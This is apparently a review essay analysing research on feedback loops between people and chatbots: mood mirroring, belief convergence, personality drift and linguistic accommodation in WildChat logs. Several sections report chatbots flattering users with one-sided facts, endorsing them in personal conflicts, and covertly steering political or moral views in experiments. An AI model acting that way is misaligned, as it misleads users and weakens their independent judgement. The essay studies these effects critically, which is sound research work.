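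The people who had talked with GPT-4 were happier on nine of the twelve topics that both groups covered, and the difference was largest on the most negative ones. Their opening messages, written before they had seen any reply, matched the journal entries in length and tone, so the prospect of talking to an AI is unlikely to explain the difference. But they spent about five minutes on each topic, compared with one minute for the journal writers, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The GPT-4 group was also older on average (45 against 37), although the benefit on negative topics remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and depression.

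Separate copies of GPT-4 then scored the tone of the text from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Over a whole conversation, the chatbot's average score was roughly 3.9 plus 0.59 times the user's. A user who averaged 2 would typically get replies averaging about 5.1, and a user who averaged 8 would get about 8.6. The chatbot mirrored people's tone but was nearly always more cheerful than they were. This was partly by design, since its instructions were to be "an empathic and therapeutic chatbot".

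Heffner and colleagues model participants' happiness using what they call sentiment prediction errors. The first error is the difference between the tone of a participant's opening message and the neutral score of 5. Each later error is the difference in tone between a later message and the opening one. The first error had more than twice the weight of the last, and those in between had no significant effect. So people were happier if their opening message was positive, and if their last message was more positive than their first. The model also predicted average happiness in the journal group fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47. But it uses only the participants' own words, so it can't show that the chatbot caused their tone to change.

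On negative topics, participants' tone rose by 0.94 points with each exchange and the chatbot's by 0.82. Heffner and colleagues conclude that people gradually adopted the chatbot's positive tone. Participants may instead have been returning to their ordinary tone. The question on depression asked them to describe a time when they felt very low, so their first message had to be bleak, and almost anything they wrote next would be less so. On positive topics, participants' tone fell by 0.37 points per exchange while the chatbot's stayed the same, which seems to fit this explanation better. The journal group can't settle the matter because its members wrote only one entry per topic. People who wrote several entries in a row on the same topic would be a better comparison.

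### Putting the numbers into the loop

The researchers also ran the cross-lagged regressions described earlier. The cross-influence was 0.35 in each direction, while the self-influence was 0.21 for the user and 0.18 for the chatbot. Each side's tone therefore depended more on the other's last message than on its own.

In the linear loop, this means that a = 0.21, d = 0.18 and b = c = 0.35. Then bc is 0.12 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.65, so the loop is well inside the stable region. How quickly a shift in mood fades depends on how it is divided between the two sides, but the slowest-fading combination shrinks with each exchange by the factor

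(a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2 = (0.39 + 0.70) / 2 ≈ 0.55

After four exchanges, about 9 percent of the shift is left. It is unclear whether the regression predicted each reply from the message it answered or from the one before. If the regression used the message being answered, the factor is about 0.42 and the shift fades even faster.

Fading here means returning to a resting level, which the chatbot can change. If the chatbot stays one point more positive than it otherwise would, the user's tone settles b/(1 − a) = 0.44 points higher. A chatbot can therefore keep someone's tone raised or lowered without a runaway feedback loop.

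The coefficients could be too low or too high. Noise in GPT-4's ratings tends to make self-influence look weaker than it is. With cross-influences of 0.35, the loop would amplify changes in tone indefinitely if both self-influences were above 0.65, which is more than three times the estimates. If both sides' tone rose because the conversation had moved on from a bleak opening, some of the cross-influence is spurious.

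The calculation also assumes that everyone responds alike, that the influence stays constant throughout the conversation, and that only the last message on each side matters. At least the first assumption is doubtful. The chatbot's last message accounted for 46 percent of the explained variation in users' tone on positive topics, but 69 percent on negative ones. A few people could also have coefficients much higher than the average. The calculation applies to the tone of messages sent to a model instructed to be supportive. Beliefs may last much longer than tone, and a chatbot that matched a user's despair would have a different effect.

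### Writing stories in a museum

In the Danish museum study, Fundal and colleagues found no sign that people followed the model's tone. Over nine days, visitors at three stations wrote stories by taking turns with GPT-4o. Each station began a new story every morning, and when one visitor or group left, the next continued it. This produced 27 stories with 3,230 interactions, each made up of a visitor's passage and GPT-4o's continuation.

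GPT-4o's tone rose and fell with the tone of the visitor's preceding passage, but the visitors' tone had no detectable relation to that of GPT-4o's preceding passage (p = 0.93). When a second language model replaced the visitors, each model's tone followed the other's. A study that used only simulated users would therefore have found mutual entrainment that was not detected with real people.

The difference from Heffner and colleagues' result may come from the task. A storyteller might follow a cheerful passage with a dragon to add conflict to the plot, whatever their own mood. Visitors also often wrote in groups and discussed what to write. In nearly a quarter of the cases where a visitor's passage followed one of GPT-4o's, the visitor had only just taken over the story. The results would also differ if part of the influence that Heffner and colleagues measured came from a shared recovery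 from a bleak opening, because the museum stories had no such opening.

In the study, early changes in the gap between a visitor's tone and GPT-4o's tended to reverse later. This "rubber-band effect" is weak evidence that anything pulled the gap back, because noise alone gives a slope of −0.5 when the later change is regressed on the earlier one. This happens because both changes include the gap at the middle stage. (If the noise is independent between stages and has variance s², the covariance of the two changes is −s² and the variance of the first is 2s².) Lasting differences between visitors don't alter the slope, because a constant gap cancels out of both changes.

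The slope of −0.45 for simulated visitors is therefore almost exactly what noise would produce, and extra noise in the middle stage could explain the slope of −0.68 for real visitors. The average visit had only about four interactions, so a stage often contained one or two, and its gap would be very noisy. The researchers could check for a real effect by shuffling the three stages within each visit and seeing whether the true order still gives a steeper slope than the shuffled orders do.

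The result is weak evidence against escalation. If the gap had kept changing in the same direction throughout many visits, the slope would have been closer to zero, or positive. But if a visitor and GPT-4o had grown gloomier together, the gap would have stayed the same, and this analysis would not have detected the change.

A similar problem affects the study's claim that visitors' surprising ideas influenced the stories more than GPT-4o's did. Fundal and colleagues used another language model to measure how surprising each passage was given the text before it (novelty), and how surprising the following text was given the passage (transience). They defined a passage's resonance, or lasting influence, as novelty minus transience. Resonance rose with novelty, with a slope of 0.97 for visitors and 0.84 for GPT-4o. But because novelty is part of the definition of resonance, the slope would be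 1 even if a passage's novelty had no effect on how surprising the following text was. These slopes are therefore not evidence that new ideas persisted.

### A few minutes at a time

All these exchanges were short:

| Experiment | Model | People | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cazalets and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20 | 8 rounds of one word each |
| Derner and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 312 | 8 minutes at most |
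| Scheinberg and colleagues | gpt-realtime | 78 | 22 turns by the learner in 10 minutes |
| Heffner and colleagues | GPT-4 | 334 | 4 exchanges in about 5 minutes |
| Fundal and colleagues | GPT-4o | 768 visitors or groups | 4 exchanges |

A slow runaway would not show up in conversations this short. If a shared mood grew 3 percent stronger with every exchange, it would be only 13 percent stronger after four exchanges, a change easily lost in the noise of a sentiment score. After a hundred exchanges, it would be 19 times as strong, unless something stopped it. Some people do talk to chatbots for that long. Heffner and colleagues mention a woman who spent 56 hours in one week talking with her chatbot boyfriend. Only logs from companion apps and other personal use come close to covering conversations on that scale.

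## Experiments with people on opinions and self-image

If the estimates from Heffner and colleagues' conversations are right, a change of mood fades within a few exchanges. A changed belief can last much longer, and the user brings it to the next conversation.

In experiments on beliefs, researchers usually ask people for an opinion, have them talk with a chatbot, and ask again. The answers can change in several ways. Suppose the woman with the unread report rates her colleague's behavior on a scale from −3 (very considerate) to +3 (very disrespectful). She starts at +1 and is 60 percent sure of her rating.

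- **Convergence** means that she moves toward the chatbot. If its replies express a rating of −1 and she moves to 0, she has converged on it, and her view has become milder.
- **Polarization** means that she moves further in the direction she already leaned, for example from +1 to +2. If the chatbot's replies express +3, she has also converged on it. If they express +1, she has moved away from it.
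- **Overconfidence** means that she becomes surer without good reason. She may stay at +1 but now be 90 percent sure, although the chatbot has told her nothing new about the colleague.

In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, confirming examples made people overconfident. They became surer, but few found the rule.

### Converging on better information

The clearest case of people benefiting from convergence involves conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, analysed two experiments with 2,193 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed. A language model summarised each description in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). With some participants, a chatbot then argued against the statement, using GPT-4 in the first experiment and GPT-5.2 in the second. Their average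 belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a change of 1.4 points in people who talked with a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when they told people that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments. Larger changes in opinion also correlated with factual argument, but not with rapport or storytelling. So these users moved toward the chatbot's position mainly because it gave them relevant evidence.

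A measure of convergence alone would not distinguish this change from a user adopting a chatbot's delusion, because in both cases the user's opinion ends up closer to the chatbot's. The change is good here because the chatbot had better evidence than the user, which no measure of similarity can detect.

After the conversation, the average rating of 65.9 was still on the believing side of the scale. Participants gave this rating immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted. And because the scale runs from "definitely false" to "definitely true", a fall from 80 to 66 is both a change of opinion and a loss of certainty.

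When a chatbot disagrees with people, they have room to move toward its view. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 percent of participants changed their opinion after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 percent for a balanced chatbot and 33 percent for one that reinforced their view. The study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the disagreeing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant.

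### When the chatbot agrees

Facts can also polarize people if a chatbot selects the ones that suit the user. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged their attitudes made them less extreme and less certain.

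*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's view and others to question it, while a control group talked about owning pets. The first experiment used GPT-4o, the second GPT-5, and the third GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. In the third, the researchers also varied whether the chatbot offered facts or merely agreed or disagreed.

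One-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation drove how much they enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that presents one-sided facts is close to the "factual sycophant" in Chandra and colleagues' model, which misleads by choosing what to report. Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so their ability to spot bias would have given them little protection against sycophancy.

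A chatbot can also be sycophantic and still make people less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after exchanging about nine messages with a chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) over about three minutes.

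Without a chatbot, the choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking with the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.22, about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann call this convergence, meaning that the users' choices became more like each other's, not that users became more like the chatbot. When they told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected even the ordinary chatbot to widen it.

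The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but the other 38 percent could include points the user had missed. After the conversation, people made less extreme choices and were more confident, both on tasks with a correct answer and on matters of preference. They also made smaller errors on the tasks with a correct answer, so at least some of their extra confidence on those tasks may have been justified.

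Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to favor their views and so discount its support, much like the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model. In line with this, the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. But those people may just be better at getting useful information from a chatbot.

Differences between the experiments help reconcile the two sets of results. Rathje and colleagues found polarization with chatbots they had instructed to agree, but according to Conlon and Schwardmann, their unmodified models had no effect on political attitudes. The topics also differed. Someone deciding how to split a budget between two imaginary goods has probably never thought about it, so almost any relevant fact is new, whereas a person with a settled view on abortion has heard the main arguments and may care about which side they are on.

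### Quarrels and self-image

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot in an eight-turn chat. One version of the chatbot endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had talked with the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked with the other.

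This looks like polarization, but the experiment can't confirm it. The researchers compared the two groups after the chat and had no neutral chatbot, so the endorsing version may have hardened people's views, the disapproving version may have softened them, or both. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people in total read a single reply to an imagined conflict. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were, and neither did telling them that a person had written the reply. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A chatbot's verdict can therefore affect people's judgement whatever its tone.

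The sycophantic replies also made people about 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. That could create a loop across conversations, in which agreement and use increase each other. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, users rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People apparently prefer agreement to disapproval but don't want more of it than today's models already provide.

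Sycophancy affects other parts of a person's self-image besides the feeling of being in the right. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked about politics with a sycophantic chatbot became more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This change was not convergence, since the chatbot displayed no personality for them to copy.

People may also converge on a chatbot's personality. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, presented in 2026, in which people's descriptions of their own personality moved toward the traits the chatbot displayed. The effect was larger in longer conversations, as expected if convergence is progressive.

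Such a result needs controls. Suppose a chatbot displays moderate extraversion, about 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who first rates themselves at 90 will, on average, give a lower rating the second time, because an unusually high first answer is partly chance. This would look like movement toward the chatbot even if the two had never talked, so researchers need to compare the results with those of people who answered twice without meeting that personality. They also need to assign conversation length at random, because people who already feel some affinity with the chatbot may both talk longer and be more open to its influence.

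### Learning a bias by repetition

The experiments so far involved one short conversation, or a few on unrelated topics. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied what happens when people meet the same bias hundreds of times. Their 1,401 participants worked with image classifiers, simple scripted algorithms and an image generator, not with chatbots, but the main experiment traces a feedback loop step by step:

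1. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53 percent of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier on those answers. It said "more sad" 65 percent of the time.
3. Fifty new people judged 300 groups of faces. Each time they answered first, then saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Over the experiment, their first answers went from 51 to 61 percent "more sad".

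These people had learned the bias, since they gave their first answer before seeing the classifier's. When the researchers used people instead of a classifier at the second step, the bias did not grow at either later step. When participants thought the classifier was a person, their rate of "more sad" answers reached only 55 percent.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers are random except that 53 percent of them are "more sad", the best way to predict them is to answer "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed that the classifier did this when trained on such answers. When they added the same imbalance to otherwise correct answers, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

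A bias of 3 points in the first group thus became about 11 points by the end of the third step. If every further trip around the loop multiplied the bias, it would grow until everyone always said "more sad". But the researchers never trained the classifier on the last group's answers, so the experiment shows the individual links in the loop but not runaway growth in the bias. The experiment, like Qiu and colleagues' theorem, applies to a single conversation only by analogy.

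The same learning can improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates drifted upward. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, this drift was about 5 points, or roughly a fifth of the algorithm's bias. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

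### Trials lasting weeks

A chatbot has far fewer chances to repeat an argument when people use it for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this for eight weeks, but only when the topic came up naturally.

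Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and surveys during the eight weeks provided no clear evidence that the effect was growing. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

This seems to be mainly because the topic rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 percent of participants in the persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the entire effect came from the other 60 percent, it was about 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. But most of them encountered the argument only a few times, often in passing.

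This is reassuring about covert persuasion on a topic the user seldom raises, but less so about delusional spirals, in which users return to the same subject day after day and the chatbot supports their view.

Changes in opinion can last for weeks after a conversation with a chatbot. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

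*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an even more durable effect. Participants discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that secretly tried to shift their judgement on half of them and talked about neutral matters on the rest. The shifts grew over the following two weeks. If participants did not return to the chatbot during that time, something other than a loop between them and the chatbot must have caused the growth, such as participants thinking over the arguments on their own.

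Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when a chatbot acts like a friend. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal computations. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had their own experiences, while the cold ones were formal and avoided any sign of a relationship.

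People who had talked with the warm versions rated the chatbot 14.5 percentage points closer to a friend, as opposed to a tool, than people who had talked with the cold versions did. Their belief that AI systems in general are conscious and have feelings was also 4.9 points stronger, though most participants still doubted it. This can count as convergence of opinion, because users moved toward what the warm chatbot implied about itself.

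Repetition seems to matter for that belief. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and a month later the warm versions had made no detectable difference to the belief. But a single conversation might have had an effect that faded within the month, so the two trials don't show how the effect builds up.

Some results suggest that the relationship stopped intensifying over time. Users' view of the chatbot as a friend formed within the first week and then stayed level. The warm versions were more engaging at first, but 62 percent of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth session. The warmest version was also less appealing than a moderately warm one.

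People's sadness at the end of their conversations, a measure of attachment, increased over the month even as they felt less understood. The increase was steeper with the warm versions. Much of it came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the coming farewell as much as growing attachment. For 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting rose while their liking for the chatbot fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

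*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some received personal topics to discuss, and 43 percent of their conversations involved emotional support. The trial found that this support changed people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

### What happened on the chatbot's side

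Most of these experiments fixed the chatbot's behavior on purpose, because that is how they isolated its effect on people:

| Experiment | People | Model | Exposure | Chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 2,193 | GPT-4, GPT-5.2 | One conversation or message | Told to oppose the belief |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | One short conversation | Mostly told to agree or disagree |
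| Cheng and colleagues | 800 in the live chat | A modified chatbot | 8 turns | Modified to endorse or disapprove |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | About 9 messages per decision | Slant toward the user measured |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 weeks | Told to oppose the user's view |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Llama-3.1-70B | 4 weeks | Warmth set by the researchers |

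These six studies are therefore good evidence about b, the cross-influence from the chatbot to the user in the linear loop, but provide very little evidence about c, the cross-influence from the user to the chatbot. None of them reports how the chatbot's own position changed from turn to turn as the user's changed. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated opinions shift during a conversation, but no person took part in those conversations.

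Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to measuring both the user and the chatbot. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. The slant was there from the start, since about 64 percent of the considerations in its first replies to standard opening messages were supportive, compared with 62 percent over whole conversations. The chatbot showed no sign of becoming more one-sided, but a three-minute conversation about an unfamiliar decision gave it little opportunity to do so.

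## Logs of everyday use: who adapts to whom

Most of the experiments with people fixed the chatbot's behavior in advance. In everyday conversations both sides can change, so logs of those conversations can show which side changes more when no researcher is controlling either. *Long-term Measurements*, a 2026 paper on studying people's use of AI over time, describes such logs as much closer to real life than experiments, but notes that nobody designed them to separate cause from effect. The companies that run the chatbots own most of the logs, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections.

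### What the public collections contain

Researchers use WildChat more than any other collection to study this question. Starting in spring 2023, its creators let people use OpenAI's models for free and without an account if they agreed to have their conversations recorded. They offered this access on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI software. According to Ai2, the research institute behind the collection, most users were developers or had some other connection to the IT sector.

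Most of these conversations are very short. The first release contained about a million conversations from 204,736 users, and *ReSURE* (2025) gives their average length as 2.54 exchanges (one user message and the reply to it). The latest release has 4.7 million conversations, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) calculates their average length as 1.7 exchanges.

Three other collections cover more models:

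- For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered a million conversations with 25 models from two public websites, one of which, Chatbot Arena, lets visitors compare chatbots. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023.
- PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, with an average of 3.4 exchanges. Participants gave their age, gender and country of birth.
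- ShareChat is the newest. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links, up to October 2025. They average 4.6 turns, but people choose what to share, so striking conversations are probably overrepresented.

WildChat's users are not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people who used the services on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6 percent of conversations in WildChat and 3.5 percent in Copilot, while programming made up 14.5 percent in WildChat and 5.1 percent in Copilot. Much of the later WildChat traffic also appears to be automated, because many prompts share a template, so Hicke and Tomlinson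 used only conversations from before September 2024.

It is also hard to follow a person from one WildChat conversation to the next. The only link between conversations is a scrambled version of the user's IP address, which can change when someone switches networks and which several people may share. About 95 percent of these scrambled addresses appear only once.

Karnam and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 300 regular ChatGPT users to request their complete histories from OpenAI and donate them. These conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for similarly active WildChat users. They also lasted an average of 16.6 hours rather than 0.4, evidently because people came back to them. WildChat may therefore poorly represent how regular users talk to ChatGPT. But the donated histories are private, and the main studies of convergence all use the public collections.

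### Who repeats whose words

Blevins measured convergence in WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The coordination score measures how much more often a reply contains a feature when the previous message contains it. Blevins calculated it for function words and for the 100 most common nouns in each language, limiting the nouns where possible to those with a synonym, so that repeating one was a choice. Blevins compared the results with two collections of written English conversations between people.

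| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to a user | 0.068 | 0.442 | 0.213 |
| A user to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| People in everyday dialogues for English learners | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.005 |
| People asking for technical help in a chat room | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| People giving that help | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.011 |

In English, ChatGPT's score was about twice the users' for function words and three times for nouns. ChatGPT also scored higher in the other seven languages. Its scores for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while users' ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT converges far more than a person would, while users accommodate it about as much as they would another person. Negations are the exception, and Blevins suggests that users may match them more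 because ChatGPT matches them so much.

The direction of this difference is plausible, but its size is doubtful because ChatGPT's messages are so much longer. Suppose that 40 percent of user messages and 80 percent of chatbot messages contain a negation, and that each side is 20 percentage points more likely to use one if the message it is replying to contains one. Doyle and colleagues' formula then gives the chatbot a score of (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.12 and the user a score of (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.04, a threefold difference even though both sides respond equally strongly.

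For nouns, length can create an even larger difference. Suppose a tenth of all conversations are about programming. In those conversations, one in every hundred words is "code", whether the user or the chatbot is writing, and the word never appears in other conversations. At the median lengths in Chen and colleagues' sample, a user message in a programming conversation (18 words) has a 17 percent chance of containing "code", and a reply (271 words) has a 93 percent chance. The coordination scores are then 0.84 for the chatbot and 0.15 for the user, even though neither is following the other.

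Blevins did not correct the scores for length. The chatbot probably adapts more, since models in the earlier sixteen-model test also repeated more words than people did, even though their replies were short. But these scores don't establish that it adapts exactly two or three times as much.

The comparison with human conversation has the same weakness. If 80 percent of a chatbot's messages contain some class of word but only 40 percent of a person's do, a score of 0.036 means that replies to the chatbot are 18 percentage points more likely to contain the class when the chatbot's message did than when it didn't. For replies to the person, the same score means a difference of only 6 points. Similar scores could therefore hide a stronger response to the chatbot.

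Blevins fitted 32 trend lines to look for change during a conversation, one for each combination of language, speaker and type of word. Ten were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Four of the ten rose and six fell, so there was no general tendency to coordinate more or less. The steepest was a fall of 0.053 per exchange in ChatGPT's score for Chinese nouns. This result may not apply to everyday vocabulary, because the Chinese list consists of words with three or more characters, such as those for "stability" and "hair dryer", and many of the most common Chinese nouns have two.

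### A small drift in users' pronouns

Chen and colleagues compared each message with the partner's previous one, and with a random message from another conversation, in 1,319 English WildChat conversations with GPT-4o. They measured similarity in ten classes of function words on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's messages were 0.068 more similar to their own user's than to a random user's, and users' messages were 0.037 more similar to their own chatbot's. (It is a coincidence that Blevins also reports 0.068, because the two studies use different scales.)

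This is better evidence that the chatbot adapts more, because every comparison in the study involves one user message and one chatbot message, so the difference in length affects both directions similarly. Part of the asymmetry may still come from the tasks users give the chatbot. When someone asks it to correct a paragraph, its reply mostly repeats that paragraph, whereas the user's next message can be about anything.

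The chatbot adapted almost immediately. Its first reply was 0.171 more similar to the user's opening message than to a random user message. From the next reply on, the difference stayed near 0.068. Users changed more slowly, with their extra similarity growing by about 0.004 per turn, or roughly 0.034 from the first turn in the analysis to the tenth.

All of this growth came from two word classes, the "I" and "you" pronouns. GPT-4o's replies contain few "I" pronouns and a moderate number of "you" pronouns, and users moved toward that pattern. No other class, including articles, prepositions and conjunctions, showed significant growth. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against simple priming, which should affect every kind of word the user reads. They suggest that users are changing how they present themselves to the chatbot.

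The finding is fragile. The overall effect is tiny, at 0.09 standard deviations, though it reaches 0.14 for "I" and 0.22 for "you". Only 662 of 1,319 conversations (50.2 percent) became more similar over time. The average is positive because the rises were larger than the falls, so it does not describe a typical conversation. This is consistent with a minority of users converging noticeably while most don't.

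Two separately written versions of the analysis program estimated the growth at 0.002 per turn (p = 0.056) and 0.004 per turn (p = 0.003). Across ten repeated draws of comparison messages, the later program's estimates ranged from 0.0028 to 0.0047. This supports the result, but the original estimate is lower than all ten. The original draw may have been unusual, or the two programs may differ in some other way.

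The choice of turns matters more. The user's second message is the first that can be compared with a reply, because the opening message has no reply before it. When Chen and colleagues left out that comparison, the growth fell to 0.002 and was no longer significant (p = 0.19). They attribute this to the smaller amount of data, but less data makes an estimate less certain and doesn't usually halve it. Much of the drift therefore seems to happen between the user's second and third messages.

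Part of the drift may also be unrelated to the chatbot, since the decline in "I" was even steeper in human telephone calls than with GPT-4o. A user who says "I" less often moves closer to GPT-4o's style whatever the chatbot does, and Chen and colleagues accept that this contributes to their result.

Users' similarity to random GPT-4o messages stayed flat, so this decline can't be the whole explanation. But a trend specific to the topic could still widen the gap without any adaptation. Suppose one user pastes in a diary for correction, a page at a time, while another asks for help with a spreadsheet. Both might begin with "I'd like you to help me". After that, the first user's pages and the chatbot's corrected versions are full of "I", while the second user and their chatbot hardly use the word. Each user's messages then resemble their own chatbot's messages more than those of the other user's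 chatbot, although nobody has changed their style.

The results by topic are compatible with this explanation. Conversations about programming or factual questions showed no growth, and creative writing showed no significant growth. Growth was strongest, at 0.008 per turn, in the 626 conversations that matched none of the keywords for the other topics. Chen and colleagues think people have more freedom to adapt in such conversations because no task dictates their wording. But this group mixes translation, brainstorming, casual chat and role-play, which differ greatly in their use of "I" and "you". The random comparison messages came from all topics, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

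In a smaller sample of 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, growth was the same size, 0.004 per turn, but not significant (p = 0.109). The GPT-4o sample includes a version of the model released in November 2024, so some of its conversations come from the period when Hicke and Tomlinson found heavy automated traffic. Most automated requests are probably too short to have entered the sample, but nobody has checked this.

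### Why the two studies disagree about change over time

Chen and colleagues agree with Blevins that the chatbot adapts more than the user, but only Chen and colleagues found that users converge progressively. The main reason is probably that the coordination score Blevins used leaves out whatever has become a habit for the user, while Chen and colleagues' measure includes it.

The two studies also grouped pronouns differently. Blevins combined all personal pronouns, so "he", "she" and "they" could mask a change in "I" and "you". The trend lines also averaged pronouns with eight other classes of function words.

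The conversations also hardly overlap in length. Blevins kept those with two to ten exchanges. Chen and colleagues state a minimum of five, but their real minimum seems to have been about ten, perhaps because WildChat counts an exchange as one turn rather than two. Of their 1,319 conversations, 1,313 include a tenth user message, whereas in Durandard and colleagues' larger WildChat sample, only about 15 percent of the conversations that reached five exchanges went on to ten. Users who stay that long may behave differently from those who leave after three or four exchanges.

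The two studies also had different results for conversations between people. Blevins found that people coordinate with each other. In Chen and colleagues' telephone calls, partners' function words were 0.031 less similar than those of strangers, and the similarity fell as the call went on. This may be because one person was telling a story while the other said "uh-huh", which would not happen in the same way in writing. Chen and colleagues say they need written conversations between people as a baseline. Blevins's technical-support chats could serve as one if somebody ran the same regression on them.

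### Matching in meaning but not in style

Durandard and colleagues found that users and chatbots don't end up with similar styles, even if they respond to each other's function words. Language style matching over whole conversations averaged about 0.68 in WildChat for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, model averages ranged from 0.63 for Llama-13B to 0.72 for Claude 2. All of these are well below the usual human range, which starts at 0.83. Larger models did not score higher.

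A user and a chatbot can have a low level of matching and still respond strongly to each other. For example, a user who writes "shorter, and drop the last bit" has a very different style from a chatbot that answers in full paragraphs, but each can still use more negations when the other does.

The score fell between the first exchange and the second, then did not change significantly after that. Durandard and colleagues conclude that users and chatbots do not adapt their styles to each other as a conversation proceeds. The early fall fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the chatbot's first reply is unusually close to the user's opening message. But Durandard and colleagues kept only conversations in which every message had at least 20 words. The median user message in Chen and colleagues' sample was shorter than that, so the two studies cover rather different users.

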